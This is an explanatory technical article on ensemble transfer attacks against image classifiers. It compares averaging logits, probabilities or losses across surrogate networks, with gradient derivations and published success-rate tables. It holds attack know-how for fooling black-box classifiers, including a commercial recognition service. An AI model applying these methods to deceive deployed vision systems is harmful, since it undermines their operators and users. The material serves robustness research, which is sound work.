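# Fusing logits, probabilities or losses when attacking several surrogate classifiers

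## What does it mean to attack several surrogate classifiers at once?

An ensemble transfer attack is a way to fool an image classifier that the attacker cannot inspect, called the victim. The attacker takes a photograph that the victim labels correctly and alters its pixels slightly until several other classifiers that the attacker has, called surrogates, mislabel it. The attacker then gives the altered photograph to the victim, hoping the victim will mislabel it too. The transfer success rate is the share of altered images that fool a victim not used in making them. Researchers run such attacks mainly to find out how robust a classifier is before anyone relies on it.

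### From picture to loss

The classifiers in question are neural networks. Each takes in the colour values of a picture and returns one raw score, a logit, for every label it knows. Most experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under 1,000 labels, so there are 1,000 logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that sum to one:

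$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}}$$

The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. The cross-entropy loss for a picture $x$ and a label $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to $y$, $J(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$. A probability of 0.99 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each colour value in the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 such values.

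A picture altered in this way, which a person can still recognize easily but the network misclassifies, is called an adversarial example. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, so it increases $J(x,y)$ for the correct label $y$. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label $y^*$, so it decreases $J(x,y^*)$. With 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels, while a targeted attack can succeed with only one.

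The attacker can also change any single colour value by at most $\epsilon$. Most studies of surrogate fusion set this limit at 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to 16 or below because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

### The sign-gradient step

If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, how should the attacker spend the allowance? Over small distances the loss is roughly linear, so a change $\eta$ raises it by about $\sum_i g_i \eta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient's entry for value $i$. The sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own entry's sign. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

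$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

They also explained why invisible changes to the input can change a model's output so much. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, this step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with $n$, which runs into the hundreds of thousands, while $\epsilon$, the limit on the change to each value, stays fixed.

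Real networks are only roughly linear, so one long step can overshoot. Kurakin and his co-authors took many short steps of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result back inside the limit:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\big\}$$

This iterated form (I-FGSM) fools the network it works on almost without fail, but its images often transfer worse than those from a single step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Images crafted on one network, Inception v3, fooled it 72.3% of the time after one step and 100% of the time after ten. Against a related network, Inception v4, success fell from 28.2% to 22.8%. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g_t$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of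 the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t,y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With the usual $\mu = 1$, the total is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far, and with $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, the image cannot leave the permitted range. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with $y^*$ and subtracts the step. Momentum raised the success rate against Inception v4 to 48.8% without lowering it on Inception v3. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still uses MI-FGSM as the default base for ensemble attacks. It sets the limit at 16/255, the step at 1.6/255 and the number of steps at 10 for untargeted attacks.

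Dividing by the L1 norm and taking the sign both discard the overall size of the gradient, so multiplying $\nabla_x J$ by a thousand leaves the next picture unchanged. With one surrogate, a weak gradient therefore works as well as a strong one that points the same way. With several surrogates, this holds only for the combined gradient. If one surrogate's gradient at some pixel is +5 and another's is −1, and the attacker adds them before taking the sign, the step is upward and the second surrogate has no influence on it. The relative sizes of the surrogates' gradients still matter a great deal, and they depend on how the surrogates are combined.

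### Why several surrogates should help

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that many adversarial examples made for one network also fool networks with different numbers of layers or different initial weights, and even networks trained on entirely separate data. Transfer is only partial, though. Some of the weaknesses an attack exploits are common to many networks and others are specific to the surrogate, and an attack on a single surrogate cannot separate them. A change that fools several dissimilar networks at once is less likely to depend on a weakness specific to one of them.

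Dong and colleagues compare this to training a model. Crafting the picture corresponds to training, and the pixels correspond to the weights. The surrogates are the training data, the victims are the test data, and transfer is generalisation. I-FGSM's poor transfer then looks like overfitting to a single training example, and the standard remedy is more data.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into definitions. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss of picture $x$ over a whole population of classifiers, and $L_E(x)$ its average over the $N$ surrogates. The attacker wants $L_P$ to be high but can only compute $L_E$. The transferability error is the shortfall in $L_P$ between the picture found and the best permitted picture, and it is at most twice the largest gap between the two averages:

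$$L_P(x_{\text{best}}) - L_P(x) \;\le\; 2 \sup_{x'} \big| L_P(x') - L_E(x') \big|$$

For simple multi-layer networks, one term in their further bound on this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, with a confidence term that falls as the number of surrogates grows.

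Yao and colleagues also advise choosing surrogates that differ from one another. Their theory alone does not establish that this helps, so the support has to come from their experiments with 54 models. Under a squared-error loss, they split $L_P$ into the error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions, and they read the variance as a reward for diversity. But that term measures how much predictions for a given picture vary across the whole population of classifiers. The formula does not show that a more varied set of surrogates will produce a picture with a higher $L_P$.

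In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran targeted attacks with between 1 and 64 surrogates, at a tighter limit of 8/255. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. With few surrogates, the results also varied widely depending on which ones were used. This matters because many comparisons of fusion methods use only three or four.

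The analogy's weak point is its assumption that surrogates and victims are independent draws from one population. Public ImageNet classifiers share training data and often design, and the 64 classifiers in the scaling study do not meet the condition, as the paper acknowledges. A victim may also belong to a family that the surrogates do not represent, and how much it helps to add surrogates of the same kind can then vary widely between victims. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM images crafted on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, fooled a vision transformer (a network that processes the picture as a sequence of patches) 14.5% of the time. A plain ensemble attack on four convolutional networks raised that to 32.2%, and raised success against Swin, another transformer, from 28.1% to 65.3%. Against an adversarially trained model, one trained on attacked images to resist them, success rose only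 from 40.6% to 43.4%.

The usual experiment, a hold-one-out test, follows from the same analogy. The researcher takes a small group of classifiers, sets one aside as the victim, crafts images on the rest and counts how many fool the victim. Each classifier takes a turn as the victim. The test uses only images that every classifier in the group labels correctly, since a mistake on any other image would prove nothing about the attack. The success rate on the surrogates themselves, which papers report as the white-box rate, measures how well the optimisation worked, not how well the attack transfers. The test can overstate transfer when the group contains closely related classifiers, because the victim may be nearly identical to one of the surrogates.

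### The first ensemble attack

The idea of crafting one image against several networks comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2017. (This is a different team from the one behind the scaling study, despite the surnames.) They had found that untargeted attacks on a single ImageNet network transferred readily, while targeted ones fooled other networks but almost never into the chosen label. Their proposal was to average the surrogates' probabilities and attack the average. In the targeted case the attacker looks for the picture $x^*$ that minimises

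$$-\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y^*\mid x^*)\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x^*)$$

Here $p_k(y^*\mid x^*)$ is surrogate $k$'s probability for the chosen label, the ensemble weights $w_k$ sum to one, and $d$ measures the distance between the altered picture and the original. The team weighted all surrogates equally and set $\lambda$ to zero because they had noticed that a search started from the original picture stayed near it anyway. The untargeted version lowers the averaged probability of the correct label.

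Their procedure differed somewhat from plain descent on this formula. At each of 100 iterations, they used Adam, a standard optimiser, to compute a separate update for each surrogate, then added the updates together. Adam rescales each gradient by its own recent size, so the updates would have had similar magnitudes even where the raw gradients did not. One therefore cannot credit the results to averaging probabilities alone.

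The test held out each of five networks in turn: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The three ResNets differ mainly in depth. The test used 100 pictures, each with a hand-picked target label far in meaning from the true one. The table gives transfer success rates in per cent, and its single-surrogate columns show the range over the four possible surrogates.

| Victim | Untargeted, one surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
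|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81 | 100 | 1–5 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87 | 99 | 1–2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83 | 98 | 0–2 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 79–81 | 94 | 1–2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95 | 95 | 0–1 | 11 |

The untargeted attacks improved even though they altered the picture less. Liu and colleagues measured a root mean square change per colour value of about 17 with four surrogates and about 23 with one. For targeted attacks the change was about 30 in both cases, so extra distortion cannot explain the rise in success from a few per cent at most to between 11% and 46%. Later experiments limited the change in each colour value to 16, which also keeps the root mean square change at or below 16. All of the averages here exceed that limit, so the two sets of results should not be compared.

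The targeted attack succeeded most often when the held-out model was a ResNet, perhaps partly because the surrogates then still included two other ResNets. The single-surrogate results give this explanation only mixed support, since untargeted adversarial images made on one ResNet did not consistently transfer better to another ResNet than images made on VGG-16 did.

The attack needed repeated steps even with several surrogates. When the team replaced the 100 iterations with one fast-gradient step on the same four-network average, the targeted success rate was 0% or 1%. They pointed out that a single gradient direction passes through the regions of very few labels, so it seldom reaches the target label's region.

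They also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial recognition service, without knowing its network, training data or label list. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content and 2% received labels close to the intended one. For images made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. This comparison is rougher than the one in the table because they judged closeness by eye and the four-network images carried more distortion (about 31 against 24). It does extend the result beyond ImageNet networks trained on the same data.

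Each surrogate produces logits, which softmax converts to probabilities, which are then used to compute a loss. The attacker can average across surrogates at any of these three stages. Logit fusion averages the logits, then applies one softmax and computes one loss. Probability fusion, the rule in Liu and colleagues' formula, averages the probabilities after the softmax. Loss fusion computes a separate loss for each surrogate and averages the losses. Dong and colleagues compared the three methods in 2017 with everything else held equal, and found that success rates against held-out victims differed.

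## How do the three fusion rules differ mathematically?

Let $z_k$ be surrogate $k$'s vector of logits for a picture, $p_k$ its softmax probabilities and $w_k$ its ensemble weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. For a correct label $y$, the three objectives are

$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_{k} w_k \log p_{k,y}$$

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_{k} w_k\, p_{k,y}$$

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log q_y, \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k} w_k z_k\Big)$$

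An untargeted attacker picks one of these objectives and increases it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, present all three and note that experiments use $w_k = 1/K$ for $K$ surrogates. Wang and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with introducing both logit and loss fusion. Researchers have not settled on one rule. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) averages logits, citing "simplicity and effectiveness", while the scaling study by Liu and colleagues averages losses.

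If all surrogates output the same probabilities, the three objectives are equal, so any difference between the rules comes from disagreement among the surrogates. This follows from the definitions above. The words "derived here" mark other results that follow from the definitions by a few lines of algebra and do not come from a cited paper.

### The gradient at each surrogate's logits

The pixels affect the loss only through the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the picture is therefore

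$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k D_k^{\top}\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}$$

where the matrix $D_k$ holds the rate at which each logit of surrogate $k$ changes with each colour value. $D_k$ is the same under every rule, so the rules can differ only in $\partial J/\partial z_k$. Write $e_y$ for the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 in position $y$ and 0 everywhere else. Then:

$$\text{loss fusion:}\quad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = w_k\,(p_k - e_y)$$

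$$\text{probability fusion:}\quad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = r_k\,(p_k - e_y), \qquad r_k = \frac{w_k\, p_{k,y}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_{j,y}}$$

$$\text{logit fusion:}\quad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = w_k\,(q - e_y)$$

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), a paper on training network ensembles, gives the algebra for a single classifier and for equally weighted probabilities. When logit $j$ rises, $p_y$ changes at the rate $p_y(1-p_y)$ if $j$ is the correct label and $-p_y p_j$ if it is not. The derivative of $-\log p_y$ is that rate divided by $-p_y$, so the factor $p_y$ cancels and the gradient with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$. Loss fusion multiplies each classifier's gradient by its weight $w_k$.

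Under probability fusion, the cancellation does not occur because the logarithm is applied to the weighted average of the probabilities rather than to each one. The term for surrogate $k$ has $p_{k,y}$ in the numerator and that average in the denominator. The resulting shares $r_k$ still sum to one, so probability fusion is loss fusion with weights that change at every step and favour surrogates that still give the correct label a high probability.

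This factor was a drawback in training because the members that gave the correct label little probability received the least gradient, so training did the least to correct them. An untargeted attacker maximizes the function that training minimizes, and the factor then helps because it gives less weight to surrogates that are already wrong.

Logit fusion averages the logits $z_k$ with weights $w_k$, then proceeds as if for a single classifier with probabilities $q$. Every surrogate therefore receives the same vector $q - e_y$, scaled by $w_k$. *Why M Heads are Better than One* points out that any averaging layer passes identical gradients to its inputs, and attributes the lower accuracy of ensembles trained that way to the resulting loss of diversity. This harm does not carry over to attacks, where the surrogates' parameters stay fixed and the gradients at the pixels still differ because the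 matrices $D_k$ differ (derived here).

Loss fusion and probability fusion both sum the same $K$ pixel gradients, one per surrogate, and differ only in how they weight them. Logit fusion can also change the direction in which it pushes each surrogate's logits. Suppose the correct label is "wolf", and the logits for wolf, husky and coyote are (6, 4, 3) on surrogate A and (6, 0, 3) on surrogate B. Surrogate A assigns husky 2.7 times the probability of coyote, so loss fusion pushes A's husky logit up 2.7 times as hard as its coyote logit. The averaged logits are (6, 2, 3), which make coyote 2.7 times as likely as husky, so logit fusion pushes both surrogates mainly towards coyote (derived here). An untargeted attack does not need the surrogates to agree on a wrong label, so pushing them towards the same one is no benefit in itself. It might help if the victim also confuses the labels that the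 surrogates all confuse.

### Saturation, and an example with two labels

With only two labels, $p_k - e_y$ always has the same direction, negative for the correct logit and positive by an equal amount for the other. One number is therefore enough to describe the gradient each surrogate receives. We use the gradient's size at the correct label's logit and call it the pull.

- Under loss fusion the pull is $w_k(1-p_{k,y})$.
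- Under probability fusion it is proportional to $w_k\,p_{k,y}(1-p_{k,y})$.
- Under logit fusion it is $w_k(1-q_y)$.

If the correct logit leads by a margin $m$, then $1-p_y = 1/(1+e^{m})$, which shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$. A classifier that is almost certain of the correct label therefore gives almost no gradient, which is called saturation. To avoid this problem, *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which tested an ensemble built as a defence, repeated its attacks without the softmax. These attacks used the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit, which has a gradient of constant size at the logits.

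With one surrogate, a small gradient does little harm, because the sign step discards its size. With several, if a saturated surrogate's gradient opposes another's at a pixel, the other gradient almost always determines the sign.

In this example, two surrogates have equal weights and the first label is correct. Surrogate A's logits stay at (6, 0), which gives the correct label a probability of 0.998. Surrogate B is correct but unsure at (2, 0), mildly wrong at (0, 1), and badly wrong at (0, 10). The table shows the pulls for each of B's settings (derived here).

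| B's logits | Loss fusion: A | Loss fusion: B | Probability fusion: A | Probability fusion: B | Logit fusion: each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.0012 | 0.060 | 0.0013 | 0.056 | 0.009 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0012 | 0.37 | 0.0019 | 0.16 | 0.038 |
| (0, 10) | 0.0012 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 | 0.44 |

While both surrogates are correct, loss and probability fusion behave almost identically, because $p_{A,y}$ and $p_{B,y}$ are both near 1 and the shares $r_k$ therefore stay close to $w_k$. Nearly all of the gradient comes from B, the less certain surrogate.

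At (0, 1), B already gives the wrong answer, yet it has about 300 times A's influence under loss fusion and about 80 times under probability fusion. This emphasis on B is misplaced if the attacker wants to fool both classifiers. Under loss fusion, it arises because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so making B's mistake worse raises the fused loss more than starting to shift A does.

At (0, 10), B's pull under loss fusion is still larger, now about 400 times A's, but under probability fusion A's pull is about 54 times B's, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls on both sides. A's pull is still tiny, but B's is so much smaller that A's gradient determines the sign at most pixels. Probability fusion switches from favoring B to favoring A when B's wrong margin equals A's correct margin, here at (0, 6). These comparisons assume that both surrogates' logits respond about equally to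 the pixels. A surrogate with larger entries in $D_k$ has more influence than its pull alone suggests.

Logit fusion divides the pull equally between the two surrogates in every row. It can also saturate (0.009 in the top row), but both surrogates share the factor $1-q_y$, so it doesn't affect the sign step (derived here). Logit fusion therefore avoids the main harm of saturation, one surrogate dominating another.

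The drawback of logit fusion is that its objective does not show which surrogate has been fooled. With two labels, it depends only on the weighted sum of the margins. At (0, 10) the averaged logits are (3, 5), so the fused classifier predicts the wrong label and the attacker counts the pair as fooled, although A still gives the correct label a probability of 0.998. The attacker can keep raising $J_{\text{logit}}$ by pushing B further without shifting A.

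The averaged probabilities also point to the wrong label in this case, though only just, at 0.501 against 0.499. Here the objective itself limits the damage. Since $\sum_j w_j p_{j,y}$ is at least $w_k p_{k,y}$ for every $k$,

$$J_{\text{prob}} \;\le\; J_k + \log\frac{1}{w_k} \quad \text{for every } k$$

where $J_k$ is surrogate $k$'s own loss (derived here). With A at (6, 0) and a weight of one half, $J_{\text{prob}}$ cannot rise above 0.696 whatever happens to B. At (0, 10) it has practically reached that ceiling, and the only way to raise it further is to move A. A high value of $J_{\text{prob}}$ is therefore proof that every surrogate has a high loss, which neither of the other objectives can offer.

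### Two kinds of average

Logit fusion is also an average of probabilities, though not the usual one. Each logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant common to all the labels of that surrogate. The softmax of the averaged logits discards those constants, which leaves

$$q_c = \frac{\prod_k p_{k,c}^{\,w_k}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_i \prod_k p_{k,i}^{\,w_k}$$

This is the weighted geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities, rescaled by $Z$ so that it sums to one. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) states the equivalence for equal weights. *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2019) adds that, among all single distributions, this mean has the smallest average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the ensemble members' distributions, which is a reason one might choose it. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative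 and is zero only when the two are the same.

Probability fusion uses the ordinary arithmetic mean. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) places both in one family, the power means

$$\Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_{k,c}^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}$$

with $r = 1$ for the arithmetic mean and the limit $r \to 0$ for the geometric one. That work concerns classification, but each value of $r$ would also define a fusion rule for attacks. Lower values give small probabilities more influence. At (0, 10), B's probability for the correct label is 0.000045. The arithmetic mean with A's 0.998 is 0.499, but the rescaled geometric mean is only 0.12. One surrogate that is very sure the label is wrong can nearly veto it for the whole group.

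The geometric form leads directly to an inequality. Taking logarithms gives

$$J_{\text{logit}} = J_{\text{loss}} + \log Z$$

A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and the arithmetic means sum to one over the labels, so $Z \le 1$ and $J_{\text{logit}} \le J_{\text{loss}}$. *Beyond Interaction Capacity* (2026) proves the two-label case differently, using the fact that the loss is a convex function of the margin. The loss at the average margin is therefore at most the average of the losses.

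*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* identifies the gap between the two. With general weights it reads

$$J_{\text{logit}} = J_{\text{loss}} - \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_k)$$

The subtracted term is the average disagreement between the fused prediction and its members' predictions. *Ensembles of Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) uses this identity to show that whenever the members of a classification ensemble disagree, the ensemble's error is below their average error. In an untargeted attack, the identity means that logit fusion rewards raising the surrogates' average loss but penalizes any image on which their predictions disagree (derived here). In a targeted attack, which lowers the loss, the same term rewards disagreement.

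Probability fusion obeys a similar inequality, $J_{\text{prob}} \le J_{\text{loss}}$, which follows from Jensen's inequality because the negative logarithm is convex. The FatFingers team proves this in its section of *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest held with the 2017 NIPS conference. The team found $J_{\text{prob}}$ hard to optimise because the logarithm ties the classifiers together, so it minimised the upper bound $J_{\text{loss}}$, in which each classifier has its own term.

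Their attack was targeted, and there the argument works: push the upper bound down and $J_{\text{prob}}$ has to stay beneath it. In an untargeted attack the attacker wants the loss to rise, and raising an upper bound forces nothing up with it. The example shows how wide the gap can become (derived here):

| B's logits | $J_{\text{loss}}$ | $J_{\text{prob}}$ | $J_{\text{logit}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
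| (0, 1) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| (0, 10) | 5.00 | 0.70 | 2.13 |

The average loss rises more than sevenfold between the two rows, although A stays the same. $J_{\text{prob}}$ is larger than $J_{\text{logit}}$ in one row and smaller in the other, so the two have no fixed order. A lower objective does not necessarily make a worse attack, because the attacker follows the objective's gradient and the inequalities compare only values.

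### The scale of the logits

When logits are averaged, surrogates with equal weights can still have unequal influence. Multiplying all of one surrogate's logits by $c > 1$ leaves its predicted classes unchanged but has the same effect on the average as raising its weight from $w_k$ to $c\,w_k$, and its contribution to the pixel gradient grows by the factor $c$ relative to the others (derived here). Adding a constant to all its logits does not change its influence, which therefore depends on the spread of the logits and not their level.

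Suppose A's logits double from (6, 0) to (12, 0) while B's stay at (0, 1), and each model's pull is still measured with respect to its original logits. Under logit fusion, A's pull is now 0.0041, twice B's 0.0020. Under loss fusion, A's pull drops from 0.0012 to 0.000006 because A becomes more saturated. If A had been wrong, doubling its logits would have increased its pull under loss fusion. Loss fusion is therefore also sensitive to logit scale, but the direction of the effect depends on whether the surrogate is right (derived here).

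Logit averaging assumes that the members produce scores of similar relative magnitude, as *Why M Heads are Better than One* noted, but not all real networks do. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) found that the standard deviation of the logits differs between convolutional networks. It proposes subtracting the mean from each surrogate's logits and dividing the result by their standard deviation times a fixed temperature, which puts the surrogates on a common scale.

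It is less clear that unequal scales do harm. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined separately trained models for different kinds of input on the CREMA-D dataset. Averaging raw logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging raw probabilities gave the lowest, and averaging probabilities after calibrating each kind of model with its own temperature came in between. Giving more influence to a model with larger logits may help if that model is more often right. But the experiment measured classification accuracy, and attacks built on a more accurate surrogate do not necessarily work better on the victim.

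### Two published explanations

Dong and colleagues found that logit fusion transferred best of the three in their 2017 tests. They explained that logits capture the logarithmic relationships between the probabilities, so a model fused by logits "aggregates the fine detailed outputs of all models", and its weaknesses are easy to find.

Logits contain no information relevant to the loss that the full probability vector lacks. Taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the logits up to one additive constant per surrogate, and the softmax removes that constant anyway.

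The claim is better stated in terms of sensitivity. When a surrogate's probability for the correct label falls from 0.9999 to 0.999 in a two-label problem, its margin shrinks by 2.3, while its probability falls by less than 0.001. This early progress therefore changes an average of logits much more than an average of probabilities. That distinguishes logit fusion from probability fusion, but it cannot explain an advantage over loss fusion, which also averages logarithms of probabilities. Logit fusion and loss fusion differ by the term $\log Z$, the disagreement among the surrogates, which the remark does not mention (derived here).

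*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) gives a more detailed account. An appendix derives the gradient for each rule and concludes that logit fusion gives a "much stronger gradient" than the other two. Comparing the derivation with the gradients above shows that it contains several errors.

The appendix gives the negative logarithm of the average model output as the objective for both logit and probability fusion. For logits, this omits the softmax, and the logarithm is undefined when the average logit is negative. The loss-fusion objective is a sum without the factor $1/K$, so its size cannot be reliably compared with that of the other objectives.

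For logit fusion, the appendix gives each surrogate the gradient $\bar p - e_y$, where $\bar p$ is the mean of the surrogates' probabilities. The correct gradient is $(q - e_y)/K$, where $q$ is the softmax of the mean logits. With two labels, using $\bar p$ instead of $q$ only rescales the surrogates' gradients by a common factor, but with more labels it can also change their direction. In the wolf example, $\bar p$ gives husky 0.058 and coyote 0.045, while $q$ gives husky 0.017 and coyote 0.047. The appendix's formula would therefore push mainly towards husky, whereas actual logit fusion pushes mainly towards coyote.

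The appendix's formula for probability fusion is $(\bar p_c - y_c)(1-p_{k,c})\,p_{k,c}$ for label $c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. It conflicts with the 2015 derivation in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, and the appendix's formula is the wrong one. Adding a constant to all of a surrogate's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the entries of a correct gradient must sum to zero. If every surrogate outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the first label is correct, the formula gives −0.032, 0.009 and 0.009, which sum to −0.014. With two labels the formula still gives the surrogates the correct relative shares, so here too the error matters only when there are three or more labels.

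The conclusion that logit fusion gives the stronger gradient would be wrong even with correct formulas. In the example with B at (0, 1), the pulls on the two surrogates add up to 0.37 under loss fusion and 0.08 under logit fusion. With B at (0, 10), they add up to 0.50 under loss fusion and 0.88 under logit fusion, so there is no general ranking by gradient strength.

Even a reliable difference in gradient strength between the rules would matter little for this kind of attack, since MI-FGSM discards the combined gradient's overall size. The pseudocode in *Bag of Tricks* omits the division by the L1 norm, so a step with a large gradient contributes more to the momentum, but taking the sign still removes any constant factor between the rules.

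Zhang and colleagues are right, however, that under logit and probability fusion, the gradient reaching one surrogate also depends on the others. Under loss fusion, that gradient, $w_k(p_k - e_y)$, depends on surrogate $k$ alone. Probability fusion brings in the others through the share $r_k$, and logit fusion through $q$. Their effect can remain after the sign step because it changes each surrogate's relative influence and, with more than two labels, which wrong labels the attack favours.

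## Which fusion rule transfers best in untargeted attacks?

Logit fusion transferred best in two experiments that compared all three rules, one from 2017 and one from 2024. With MI-FGSM, it led probability fusion by an average of 3 to 9 percentage points and loss fusion by 6 to 10. An attacker gains more from momentum or from a better set of surrogates. Both experiments used only convolutional surrogates.

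### The 2017 comparison

Dong and colleagues ran a hold-one-out test on four ImageNet networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152), giving the three surrogates equal weights. They tested each fusion rule with FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on 1,000 images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table shows transfer success rates in per cent, in the order logit / probability / loss fusion.

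| Victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7 / 42.7 / 42.2 | 72.1 / 62.7 / 63.1 | 87.9 / 83.3 / 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 39.9 / 36.5 / 36.2 | 61.0 / 52.4 / 50.2 | 81.2 / 77.4 / 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8 / 35.8 / 35.2 | 54.4 / 46.9 / 45.9 | 76.5 / 73.9 / 70.8 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 35.9 / 34.6 / 34.1 | 43.5 / 41.0 / 40.1 | 69.6 / 67.0 / 65.2 |
| Mean | 40.1 / 37.4 / 36.9 | 57.8 / 50.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 75.4 / 72.6 |

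Logit fusion has the highest success rate in all twelve cells. Probability fusion beats loss fusion in eleven and trails it by 0.4 points in the other. Some of these differences are too small to be strong evidence individually, since a success rate near 75% on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The consistency across cells is stronger evidence, although the cells are far from independent because they share the same pictures and four networks.

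With MI-FGSM, the best fusion rule beats the worst by about 6 points, whereas adding momentum to I-FGSM gains 21 to 25 points, depending on the rule. Momentum also cuts logit fusion's lead over probability fusion from 7.0 points to 3.4, so the gains from momentum and logit fusion partly overlap.

In the same paper's single-surrogate results with MI-FGSM, using the surrogate that transferred best to each victim gives an average success rate of about 59%. Attacking three surrogates raises this to 72.6% with loss fusion and 78.8% with logit fusion. Even loss fusion, the weakest rule, therefore achieves about two thirds of the gain that logit fusion does. This fraction is an underestimate, because a real attacker cannot know in advance which single surrogate will transfer best.

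Using several surrogates also changes the effect of taking more steps. I-FGSM usually transferred worse than FGSM with one surrogate, but with three it transferred better under every rule and against every victim. This fits the comparison with overfitting, since an attacker can optimise for longer when the image has to fool several networks.

Dong and colleagues tested only logit fusion against adversarially trained victims. With six surrogates and 20 steps, MI-FGSM fooled the three victims between 23.3% and 40.3% of the time. They also used logit fusion in the entry that won the untargeted attack contest at NIPS 2017. The win is evidence that the whole attack works well, but we can't tell from it how much the fusion rule contributed.

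### A wider gap in 2024

Zhang and colleagues compared the rules on a more varied set of networks. Their surrogates were four convolutional networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet. The victims were two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNeXt-50, and two transformers, ViT and Swin. They ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with the usual perturbation limit of 16/255 on 10,000 images, ten for each ImageNet label.

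Judging by the ranking the paper gives for its experiments, logit fusion scored 82.3%, probability fusion 73.5% and loss fusion 72.4%. Logit fusion therefore led by 8.8 and 9.9 points, compared with 3.4 and 6.2 points in 2017. An attack on one surrogate at a time scored 85.2%. The order of the three rules held when the team gave each surrogate a different random transformation of the picture, such as a shift or a rotation. Logit fusion then reached 86.5%, against 75.0% for probability fusion and 73.1% for loss fusion.

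The rates are surprisingly high given that half the victims are transformers. If the four victims count equally, an attack that always fooled both convolutional networks would still have to fool the transformers about 65% of the time on average to reach 82.3%. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, MI-FGSM with logit fusion on four convolutional surrogates fooled ViT-B 54.7% of the time and Swin-B 52.0%.

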